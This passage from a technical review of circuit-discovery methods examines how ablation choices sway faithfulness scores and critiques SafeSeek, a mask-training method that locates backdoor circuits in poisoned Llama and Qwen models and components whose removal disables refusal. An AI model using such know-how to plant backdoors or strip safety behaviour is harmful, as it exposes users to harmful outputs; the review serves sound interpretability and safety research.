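"Interpretability in the Wild" reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when whole components were replaced with averages at specific token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which matches the original claim about the circuit more closely, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the score, and so did inserting values from single counterfactual prompts instead of averages. Some combinations gave scores below zero. If the original researchers had used one of those combinations, they might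 have doubted the circuit or included different edges.

The correct circuit can depend on the ablation. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered two compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but poorly when it used counterfactual values. Miller and colleagues explain why, using a compiled model that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". The model uses one edge only for each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge's values with those from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing them with zeros breaks the model. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared each search's result with the correct circuit for the ablation it used, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

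The same applies to refusal. If a researcher takes her replacement values from a matched harmless request, everything the two requests share stays intact, so the circuit needs to contain only what separates harmful from harmless. If she uses zeros instead, the circuit must also contain whatever the model needs to read the request and write a sentence. Both are legitimate "refusal circuits", but a faithfulness score for one is no evidence about the other.

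### Can the score pick the better of two circuits?

A score that depends on the ablation could still be useful for ranking circuits if the better circuit usually scores higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* using pairs of circuits of the same size.

They used fourteen tasks. For four of them, earlier researchers had found circuits by hand in pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation and predicting acronyms. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small models that researchers built to carry out specified computations, so the correct circuits are known.

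Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness, $F$, was the negative KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, measured on 100 validation prompts. Behaviour, $Q$, was the share of answers that matched the full model's on 100 different prompts. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ counted correct years instead.) A pair is misranked if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

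where $B$ is the circuit with better behaviour and $W$ the one with worse. Geng and colleagues always measured $Q$ with resampling, which takes replacement values from other prompts. They measured $F$ with resampling, averages and zeros in turn.

They began without any search method, by swapping some parts of each known or hand-found circuit for parts outside it. With resampling, the worse of two edited circuits scored higher in 4% to 8% of pairs on the pretrained tasks and in 1% to 16% on InterpBench. With zeros, the figure for Greater-Than rose from 4% to 53%, so the score was wrong more often than right. On one InterpBench task, no edited circuit scored above the known one, yet the score still misranked 4.5% of pairs of edited circuits under resampling, so a score that recognises the correct circuit may not reliably rank imperfect ones.

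Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns by optimisation which edges to keep. They ran each method with thirty random seeds on each of the fourteen tasks, producing 1,680 circuits, and cut each circuit to the size of the known or hand-found circuit for its task. After discarding duplicates, they compared pairs of circuits from the same method and task. The table gives the share of pairs in which the worse circuit scored higher.

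| Method | Pretrained, resampling | Pretrained, averages | Pretrained, zeros | InterpBench, resampling | InterpBench, averages | InterpBench, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 7.2% | 10.8% | 29.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 51.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 16.2% | 15.4% | 38.9% |

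EAP-IG's rates on InterpBench are low partly because its circuits averaged 100% agreement with the model on seven of the ten tasks, and Geng and colleagues did not count ties as errors.

Most of the mistakes lowered $Q$ only slightly under resampling. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points on the pretrained tasks and 0.11 on InterpBench. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. A fresh set of test prompts could easily reverse such a small difference, and Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap for these rates. On the pretrained tasks, only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of five points or more, under 1% of all pairs. The rates of 13% to 24% therefore greatly overstate how often a researcher would pick a noticeably worse circuit.

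Larger losses are more common when the candidates vary more in quality. Among the edited circuits, again with resampling, 12% of misranked pairs on the pretrained tasks and 24% on InterpBench lost at least five points.

Zero ablation also produced larger losses. On the pretrained tasks, about 10% of all pairs of discovered circuits were misranked and at least five points apart. But $Q$ relied on resampling, so these results partly reflect disagreement between two kinds of ablation. A researcher who thought zero ablation was the better test could treat the same disagreement as evidence against resampling. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that $Q$ measures behaviour, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

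Changing the formula for faithfulness did not help much. On the pretrained tasks with resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of circuit pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. Across the three kinds of ablation, all three formulas ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so agreement among them does not independently confirm a ranking.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs that the circuit's components receive, and a circuit can score well because it works on these unusual inputs. To test this, they chose 100 pairs that differed by at least half a point and stayed misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the full model's values on some of the connections outside them. They tried up to 50 random selections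 per pair, restoring between 5% and 80% of the eligible groups of connections.

In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60, restoring the smallest share was enough. This is good evidence that the inserted values affect which circuit ranks higher, but weaker evidence that they explain misranking in general, because fifty attempts give the search many chances to succeed. We would need to know how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking to interpret the 96 successes. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new score because the restored values may also supply information that the circuit would not have computed.

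### Comparing a circuit with chance

A faithfulness score of 0.8 is unimpressive if random circuits of the same size also reach 0.8. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They built 100 random circuits out of paths from the model's input to its output, then counted how many were less faithful than the candidate circuit. The candidate passed if they could conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it was more faithful than over 90% of such circuits. By the binomial formula, it had to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

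They tested four published circuits from trained transformers, which were IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation and induction (the pattern-continuing circuit described at the start). All four did far better than chance. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. A large random circuit can still fail because it lacks a few crucial edges, so this test shows that a circuit contains important edges, but not that it describes them accurately.

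Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- The independence test ablates the circuit and asks whether the remaining model's performance still varies with the full model's from prompt to prompt. Any link means that the circuit has missed something relevant, so this is a test of completeness.
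- For minimality, they added a random path to the circuit and measured how much removing one of its new edges changed the output. Every original edge should matter more than most of these presumably useless ones.

| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
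| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Some of the failures were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each prompt, so a circuit that was far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no failure in the data, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

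A test of whether a circuit is necessary should also include a comparison with random circuits. Ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits of equal size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the Python documentation circuit no longer stood out from them. With counterfactual values, but not with zeros, ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from an ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

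Refusal studies need the same controls. Park and colleagues also tried ten random heads. Without that comparison, the drop in attack success after their repair would have looked like proof that they had found the right heads.

Another control is to run the entire search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search finds an equally convincing circuit there, the original result is no evidence of anything the model learned. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability methods are prone to "dead salmon" findings, named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. The normalised score is poorly suited to this control because a random model barely distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, so the denominator will often be close to zero.

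For refusal, the base model before safety training is a stricter control than a model with random weights, because it can read the request but has not yet learned to refuse reliably. Shen Li and colleagues used base models as controls when they looked for safety layers. None of these controls tests stability. Méloux and colleagues point out that measures such as faithfulness and minimality assess the circuit a researcher already has, and that a second search might return a different one.

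### Which search methods score best?

Search methods can be compared fairly only if they share the same tasks, counterfactuals and scoring rules. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides these for IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It scores circuits on a private test set, which for IOI contains names that do not appear in the public data.

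They also avoid judging a method by a single circuit size. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the model's edges, and $f$ is the normalised score, they calculate

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures faithfulness, because it is zero when circuits of every size match the full model. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds components that help with the task, so it is closer to a measure of sufficiency.

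One further model was built like those in InterpBench to do IOI with a known circuit, so its edges could be checked directly. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen edge from the correct circuit higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | AUROC: known circuit |
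|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| UGS, a learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

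Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both CMD and CPR, with several other methods close behind. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

Methods with better CMD scores were not always better at finding the known circuit. EAP-IG with blended activations did well on both measures in these tests, but EAP with average values had a higher AUROC than EAP-IG with blended inputs despite far worse CMD scores. This comparison covers only one model and one task, so the ranking by AUROC may not hold elsewhere. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with counterfactual values, which favours methods that search with them.

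CMD is also insensitive to how well very small circuits perform. The area is measured over the share of edges in the circuit, so recovering nothing until circuits contained 1% of the model's edges would add only about 0.01 to a method's score. That may be why the leading methods have such similar scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of matched size and found that ACDC's circuits recovered far more of the model's accuracy than EAP-IG's. ACDC was not among the MIB baselines.

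*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight methods that three teams entered in a community competition later that year. One team averaged the edge scores of three EAP variants and a learned mask, which raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1, so the higher score means that the team's circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer even more. Raising CPR this way is useful for finding components that help with a task, but not for describing what the model does.

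Another team addressed the instability of edge scores by resampling the training prompts and dropping edges that helped on some samples and hurt on others. They also changed how they combined the remaining edges into a circuit. On IOI, this lowered CMD from 0.03 to 0.02 in GPT-2 small and from 0.02 to 0.01 in Qwen-2.5. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. A third team's method, which scores whole paths instead of edges, did very well on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02) and badly in Qwen-2.5 (0.57). Arad and colleagues suggest that combining methods is promising, but no entry did best in every case.

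None of these benchmark tasks involves refusal. They all have short answers that a program can mark right or wrong, so they avoid two problems that arise when researchers score a safety circuit by its answers.

### Two ways to misread a refusal result

A model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) because it no longer works. The invented figures below compare a full model with two circuits on 100 harmful requests. Each circuit runs with the rest of the model ablated.

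| Response | Full model | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 95 | 93 | 20 |
| Harmful answer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unreadable text | 0 | 2 | 75 |
| ASR | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Both circuits match the model's ASR perfectly, although Circuit 2 mostly produces nonsense. The danger of missing this is greatest in a test of sufficiency, which ablates nearly everything, and in work on backdoors, where the aim is to lower ASR. When a researcher instead ablates a refusal circuit to see whether harmful answers increase, a broken model makes the circuit look less important than it is. Zhou and colleagues suspected this when their larger groups of heads had smaller effects. Counting clear refusals, harmful answers and unreadable text separately exposes the problem in both cases. A researcher editing a model that people will keep using also needs to check its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

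Refusal scores can also miss harmful answers that begin cautiously. A model may open with a warning that the activity is illegal and then explain how to do it. The phrase list that Zhou and colleagues used would count that answer as a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares the logits for a refusal token and a compliance token. This comparison has the same weakness if it covers only the start of the answer, before any harmful content could appear.

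This can produce a near-perfect faithfulness score for a circuit that does not keep the model safe. If the full model and the circuit both begin with "I cannot", their first-token logits may agree closely, even if the model then stops and the circuit goes on to give the instructions. To detect the difference, a researcher has to let both write complete answers and have a person or a separate model judge the content. Automated judges make mistakes, so she should check a sample of their verdicts by hand, as Li and colleagues did when they compared GPT-4's labels with a human rater's.

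## Does learning the circuit by optimisation solve the problem?

Learning a circuit by optimisation avoids some weaknesses of ranking methods, but separate runs can still return different circuits. It also introduces a problem, because the optimisation can assemble a behaviour from components that do not produce it in the intact model.

The method gives every component an on/off switch, called a mask, and trains all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. Yu and colleagues apply this method to refusal and backdoors in SafeSeek (ICML 2026), which they call "universal" attribution.

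### From Edge Pruning to SafeSeek

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put a mask $z$ on every edge of a model. If an edge normally carries the value $y$, and carries $\tilde{y}$ on the counterfactual input, the masked edge delivers

$$z\,y + (1-z)\,\tilde{y}$$

A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 replaces its value, as in ordinary patching. During training, the masks can take values in between so that gradient descent can adjust them in small steps. The loss combines the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's with a penalty on the number of edges. After training, the researcher rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

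Because all the masks change together, the search can take account of how removals combine. EAP scores each edge as if the others stayed in place, and ACDC never reconsiders a deletion. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, using 200 examples and circuits with about 3.4% of the edges:

| Method | KL divergence from the full model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
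| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges answered 79% of true-or-false logic questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

Edge Pruning trains a circuit to match the model's own outputs, but researchers can also choose the target outputs. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) trains a mask to select components whose patching produces results specified in advance. DiscoGP, a later method described in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), trains masks over both weights and edges so that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and the rest of the model performs badly.

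### How SafeSeek trains its masks

SafeSeek can mask weights, neurons, attention heads or layers, although Yu and colleagues tested only neurons and heads. Each unit $u$ has a mask $m_u$ between 0 and 1. The general loss is

$$D_{KL}\left(p(y \mid x; G) \,\|\, p(y \mid x; G_m)\right) + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

where $G$ is the full model and $G_m$ is the masked one. The KL term rewards the masked model for matching the full model, while the sum charges it for every unit it keeps. The setting $\lambda$ determines how high that charge is.

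SafeSeek does not mask edges, so what Yu and colleagues call circuits are sets of components, like the results of the earlier methods they criticise.

Masks with in-between values cause trouble when the researcher rounds them. Suppose ten neurons each have a mask of 0.4, and the model works well with 40% of their usual contribution. Rounding at 0.5 turns off all ten, and the contribution disappears. SafeSeek avoids this with a straight-through estimator:

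$$m_u^{\text{ste}} = m_u + \text{sg}(\hat{m}_u - m_u)$$

Here $\hat{m}_u$ is the rounded mask, and $\text{sg}$ means that the bracket is treated as a constant during training. The two $m_u$ terms cancel, so the model always runs with each unit fully on or fully off. The gradient still passes through the first $m_u$, so training can adjust the mask by small amounts. A neuron with a mask of 0.55 is fully on, and it switches off completely if training lowers the mask to 0.49.

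When Yu and colleagues left out the estimator in a backdoor experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the search removed only 0.10% of neurons, but the model collapsed. It scored 0% on the maths test GSM8K, compared with 72% with the estimator, and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is about what guessing would give. The attack success rate (ASR) was also 0%, which Yu and colleagues correctly attribute to the collapse. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* reports that rounding masks learned without an estimator usually made little difference, so the collapse may be specific to SafeSeek's design.

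### Training two masks at once

For backdoors, SafeSeek trains a pair of masks. One defines a "clean subgraph", meant to behave normally even when the trigger is present. The other defines a small "backdoor circuit", meant to carry out the attack alone. Their losses, averaged over the training prompts, are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = \ell(G_{\text{clean}}(x), G(x)) + \ell(G_{\text{clean}}(\text{Tri}(x)), G(x))$$

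$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} = -\ell(C_{\text{bkd}}(x), G(x)) + \ell(C_{\text{bkd}}(\text{Tri}(x)), y)$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs, $x$ is an ordinary prompt, $\text{Tri}(x)$ is the same prompt with the trigger, and $y$ is the attacker's chosen output. The minus sign rewards the backdoor circuit for departing from the model's normal answers on ordinary prompts.

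A further penalty is meant to keep the two sets apart. With the settings for the neuron-level backdoor search, each neuron costs

$$m_{\text{clean}}\,m_{\text{bkd}} + 0.5\,(1 - m_{\text{clean}}) + 5\,m_{\text{bkd}}$$

The penalty is 0 for a neuron only in the clean subgraph, 0.5 for one in neither the clean subgraph nor the backdoor circuit, 5.5 for one only in the backdoor circuit, and 6 for one in both.

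Refusal experiments use the same design. One mask defines an "unsafe" subgraph that should stop refusing harmful requests, and the other defines a safety circuit that should refuse them.

The general loss trains the masked model to behave like the full model, whereas these paired losses train it to produce the outputs the researchers want. Training can therefore succeed by creating the desired separation, even if the original model was not organised that way.

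### What happened when SafeSeek removed components

Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with triggers that made the models refuse ordinary requests, answer harmful ones, or mislabel news articles. For each backdoor, they trained masks on 100 examples, then tested them on the same kind of data and on a different dataset with the same kind of trigger.

| Backdoor | Model | Neurons removed | ASR in domain | ASR out of domain |
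|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama | 0.42% | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Refusal | Qwen | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Harmful answers | Llama | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Harmful answers | Qwen | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
| Mislabelling | Llama | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
| Mislabelling | Qwen | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

The best result was for the refusal backdoor in Llama, where the model also went back to answering triggered prompts normally. On the out-of-domain prompts, word overlap with reference answers rose from 3.5% to 45.5%, close to the 44.9% measured before poisoning. The MMLU score fell by 1.6 points. The mislabelling backdoor, which is triggered by a poetic style rather than a fixed string, still worked on 30.1% of the out-of-domain prompts in Llama.

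For refusal itself, Yu and colleagues removed 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons in Llama. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.8% to 96.9% on requests like those used for training, and from 7.9% to 81.5% on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks. In Qwen, it rose from 0.3% to 99.2% on the first kind of request and from 6.3% to 94.2% on AgentHarm. This is strong evidence of functional transfer, because the masks were not trained on AgentHarm. Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, also fell from 69.7 to 64.2, so the removed components were not used only for safety.

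When the search could remove only neurons, removing 0.32% of them raised the attack success rate on Llama to 96.1% in domain and 96.6% out of domain. When it could remove only heads, it removed 8.89% of them and raised the rate to about 60% in both settings. The heads in the mixed result were therefore unnecessary for disrupting refusal.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to be more helpful, using the safety circuit to limit the loss of safety. With this method, the share of harmless responses on AdvBench fell from 94.5% to 93.8% in Llama and from 100% to 99.2% in Qwen. With ordinary LoRA training, it fell to 89.8% in Llama and 97.6% in Qwen. According to the abstract, the training leaves out the circuit, but in the formula for the method, only the circuit is trained. Either way, repeating the training with an equal number of random components in place of the circuit would show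 whether the choice of components mattered.

### The removed set is not the sufficient set

Yu and colleagues use the name "safety circuit" for two different sets of components. Removing the first set, 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons, disrupts refusal in Llama. The second set, which they say is enough for refusal, has 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons. Llama has 1,024 heads, so the first set contains about 31 and the second about 3, and at least 28 heads in the first set are not in the second. At least two fifths of the neurons in the second set are not in the first.

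This is easy to miss because Yu and colleagues use "sparsity" in two senses. For Llama's refusal backdoor, they describe the removed set as a circuit with 0.42% sparsity, meaning that it contains 0.42% of the neurons. They give the sufficient circuit a sparsity of 98.3%, meaning that it leaves out 98.3% of the neurons and contains 1.7%. Some sufficient circuits are much larger, such as the one for mislabelling in Llama, which contains 8.9% of the neurons, more than 60 times as many as the removed set for mislabelling.

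For Llama's refusal backdoor, the sufficient circuit and the set of removed neurons also have little in common. The circuit contains about 1.7% of the neurons, and its overlap with the clean subgraph contains 1.70%. Allowing for rounding, at least 96% of the circuit therefore lies inside the subgraph that supposedly no longer has the backdoor. At most about 13% of the removed neurons can belong to the circuit.

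The clean subgraph contains nearly all of the backdoor circuit. Yu and colleagues interpret the small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities, but the overlap could not exceed 1.7% of the neurons because the circuit contains only that many. The penalty encouraged the search to move these neurons out of the clean subgraph. They may have remained because the subgraph needs them for ordinary text, or because training ended before the search could remove them.

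The clean subgraph could contain almost the whole backdoor circuit and still not perform the attack if the few missing neurons are essential. The backdoor circuit may also give the attacker's output only because everything else is switched off. A simple test would be to remove the sufficient circuit from the full model and see whether the backdoor stops working. The paper's validation formula requires testing the same set both alone and by removal, but the reported results use a separate mask for each test.

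The evidence that the small safety circuit can refuse on its own is weaker still. In Llama, the circuit's ASR was 0% on both sets of harmful requests, but the full model's was 7.9% on AgentHarm, so the two do not match there. A circuit that refused every request or produced only nonsense could also score 0%, and Yu and colleagues give no results for this circuit on harmless requests. The backdoor circuit passed a harder test, because it had to produce the attacker's output when the trigger was present and avoid it otherwise.

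### How universal is it?

SafeSeek is universal only in the sense that one training procedure can search different kinds of component for different behaviours. It worked on two model families, three backdoors and refusal, a broader range than most earlier safety studies covered. But Yu and colleagues trained new masks for each model and behaviour, and changed the penalties by hand according to the task and the type of component.

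SafeSeek starts from scratch each time it searches for a circuit, a limitation that *MechRL* (2026) points out in existing circuit-finding methods. A reusable search would be closer to what "universal" suggests. *MechRL* trains one search policy on many behaviours and reports that the policy can find circuits for behaviours absent from its training.

Yu and colleagues say that earlier safety attribution methods generalise poorly and are unreliable, but they did not run SafeSeek against them on the same models and requests. SafeSeek may well be better, but its results do not establish that. The appendix describes Ships, Sahara, ACDC and Edge Pruning but reports no comparison with them. Its formula for Ships also uses the fall in the probability of refusal, whereas Zhou and colleagues used KL divergence.

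### Would another run find the same circuit?

Yu and colleagues do not compare masks trained with different random seeds or different sets of requests, so their tests show that the circuit's function transfers, but not whether its structure is stable.

The penalty for size can make the choice of components arbitrary. Suppose heads A and B can each produce a refusal alone. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for keeping both and $\lambda$ for keeping only one, which loses no accuracy. The search therefore has two equally good solutions, and small differences in the starting values or the order of the examples may determine which one it finds.

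Bhaskar and colleagues found this kind of variation when they ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on three tasks. The circuits were nearly equal in size and faithfulness, but the overlap between any two was usually 0.5 to 0.7. By contrast, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports highly consistent results across five seeds for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, although it compares heads and the amount kept in each layer, not individual edges.

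A stable result for one behaviour also doesn't guarantee a stable result for another in the same model. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained an image model to find the odd one out among four pictures, using a rule about whether one shape was inside another and a rule about the number of shapes. They trained three masks for each rule. The masks for the "inside" rule had an overlap of at least 0.96 in every layer, while the overlap for the "number" rule was between 0.13 and 0.52.

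Méloux and colleagues argue that the sampling problem they measured in EAP methods affects any search that selects components using a limited dataset. SafeSeek uses 100 training examples to choose among several hundred thousand neurons.

Researchers find even greater differences when they look for them. Xi Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used DiscoGP to find an IOI circuit in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 0.04. Each circuit chose the correct name every time when the researchers set all edges outside it to zero. An ordinary second search has no penalty for reusing edges, so the figure of 0.5 to 0.7 is a better guide to what a repeat would find.

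Xi Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several real mechanisms for the task, and that this redundancy exists during normal operation. But when they removed the 1,158-edge circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although it still contained 93% of the other circuit's edges. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the other circuit may work only when the rest of the model is off.

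Researchers could look for a stable part of a circuit by comparing several ordinary searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with ACDC circuits for copying a word. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Nobody has shown that SafeSeek's masks have a comparable shared part.

### Can a mask create the behaviour it seems to find?

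A mask can make a network do something that the full network cannot. Suppose an output receives the same input $x$ through two weights, 0.7 and −0.7. The full network always gives 0. Switching off the negative weight gives $0.7x$, so the masked network passes on its input. Neither weight was retrained, and the full network had no mechanism for passing on $x$, so the behaviour comes from the choice of which weight to remove.

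The same thing happens in networks with random weights, where the mask contains everything the network has learned. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), masks raised the accuracy of untrained networks to 80% at recognising handwritten digits and 24% at classifying small photographs. Guessing would give 10% on either task. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) used a better search for masks and matched the performance of a trained network without changing the random weights. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) applied such masks to translation.

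A pretrained language model contains much more structure that a mask can use than random weights do. SafeSeek's backdoor training directly rewards the attacker's output, so it could assemble a new circuit that produces that output from neurons that normally do something else. Success on new prompts does not rule this out, because ordinary fine-tuning also creates behaviours that generalise beyond the training examples.

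The objection is strongest for the sufficient circuits, which run with more than 90% of the neurons switched off, a state unlike the model's normal operation. By contrast, removing 0.42% of the neurons leaves the rest of the model nearly intact. This removal also stops the backdoor, which may be enough for a developer who only wants to repair the model. But training a removal mask resembles fine-tuning, since both adjust the model until it gives the desired answers, so the removed neurons may not be where the backdoor was stored.

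*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) suggests how to test for this. Cao, Sanh and Rush trained masks on the language model BERT and on copies with some or all of its weights reset to random values. They also trained a small classifier on top, so the results did not depend on the masks alone.

| Task | Trained BERT | Main layers reset | Word vectors reset too |
|---|---|---|---|
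| Labelling parts of speech | 93% | 88% | 72% |
| Working out sentence structure | 87% | 54% | 40% |

For sentence structure, the large gap is good evidence that the mask relied on something BERT had learned. For parts of speech, the evidence is weaker, because the trained model scored 93% and a control model with random main layers still reached 88%. The weights that Cao and colleagues kept were also concentrated in particular layers of the trained model, but were spread evenly across the layers of the control model.

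Lepori and colleagues ran a similar control and found that testing sufficiency was less informative than testing removal. Even in randomly initialised networks, they could find subnetworks that followed one rule and not the other. Removing a subnetwork often selectively damaged performance on the rule it followed in trained networks, but not in random ones. Removal was an independent check because they had trained each mask only to find a subnetwork that followed a rule. SafeSeek trains directly on the effect of removal, so it lacks that check.

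The best control for SafeSeek's backdoor circuit would be the model before poisoning. A researcher would train a mask of the same size on that model to produce the attacker's output whenever the trigger appears. If 1.7% of the neurons are enough to do this in a model that was never trained on the trigger, the circuit's success is not evidence of where poisoning stored the backdoor. The base model would be the equivalent control for the safety circuit.

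Removal needs a different control, because the unpoisoned model has no backdoor to remove. A researcher could train a mask to remove 0.42% of the neurons so that the model answers every question about cooking with the same fixed sentence. No one planted that behaviour, so there is no cooking circuit to find. If the training still succeeds, the method can find a small set of neurons whose removal has a large and specific effect even where no circuit exists.

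## What must a method show before its circuits can be trusted?

A method must show that the components it finds control the behaviour, and that repeating the search gives a compatible result. No single published standard covers all of this, but several proposals together come close.

### Control over safety

Li and colleagues set three requirements for a safety region, inspired by knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model and is meant to leave the rest unchanged.

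A method is reliable if changing the components it finds changes how safely the model behaves. To test this, a researcher ablates the components, scales them, or freezes them during harmful fine-tuning, then measures the attack success rate (ASR). The result can depend on the intervention. The weights that Wei and colleagues found passed under ablation but failed under freezing. A pass shows that the components affect refusal in one kind of test, but not that the method found all of them.

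Locality means that the same change leaves other abilities intact. It is usually measured by accuracy on ordinary tasks, such as maths and general knowledge. This can miss the most likely side effect, which is that the model refuses harmless requests. A model could start refusing every request that mentions a knife without losing any accuracy in maths. The test should therefore include harmless requests that look harmful. Even a model that passes may have lost abilities that the test didn't cover.

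The remaining requirement is convergent identifiability, which Li and colleagues tested with ten datasets. The ideal overlap is 1, but a high overlap means little unless the same components also pass the other two tests.

Li and colleagues give no minimum change in ASR for reliability and no maximum loss for locality, so researchers have to choose these limits themselves, preferably before they see the results.

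### How much stability is enough?

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean pairwise overlap is above 0.8. They also recommend reporting how much the circuit's error varies between resamples and adding a warning when a circuit misses the threshold.

Small circuits can miss this threshold because of a single edge. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75. Stability reports should therefore give the size of the circuits as well as their overlap.

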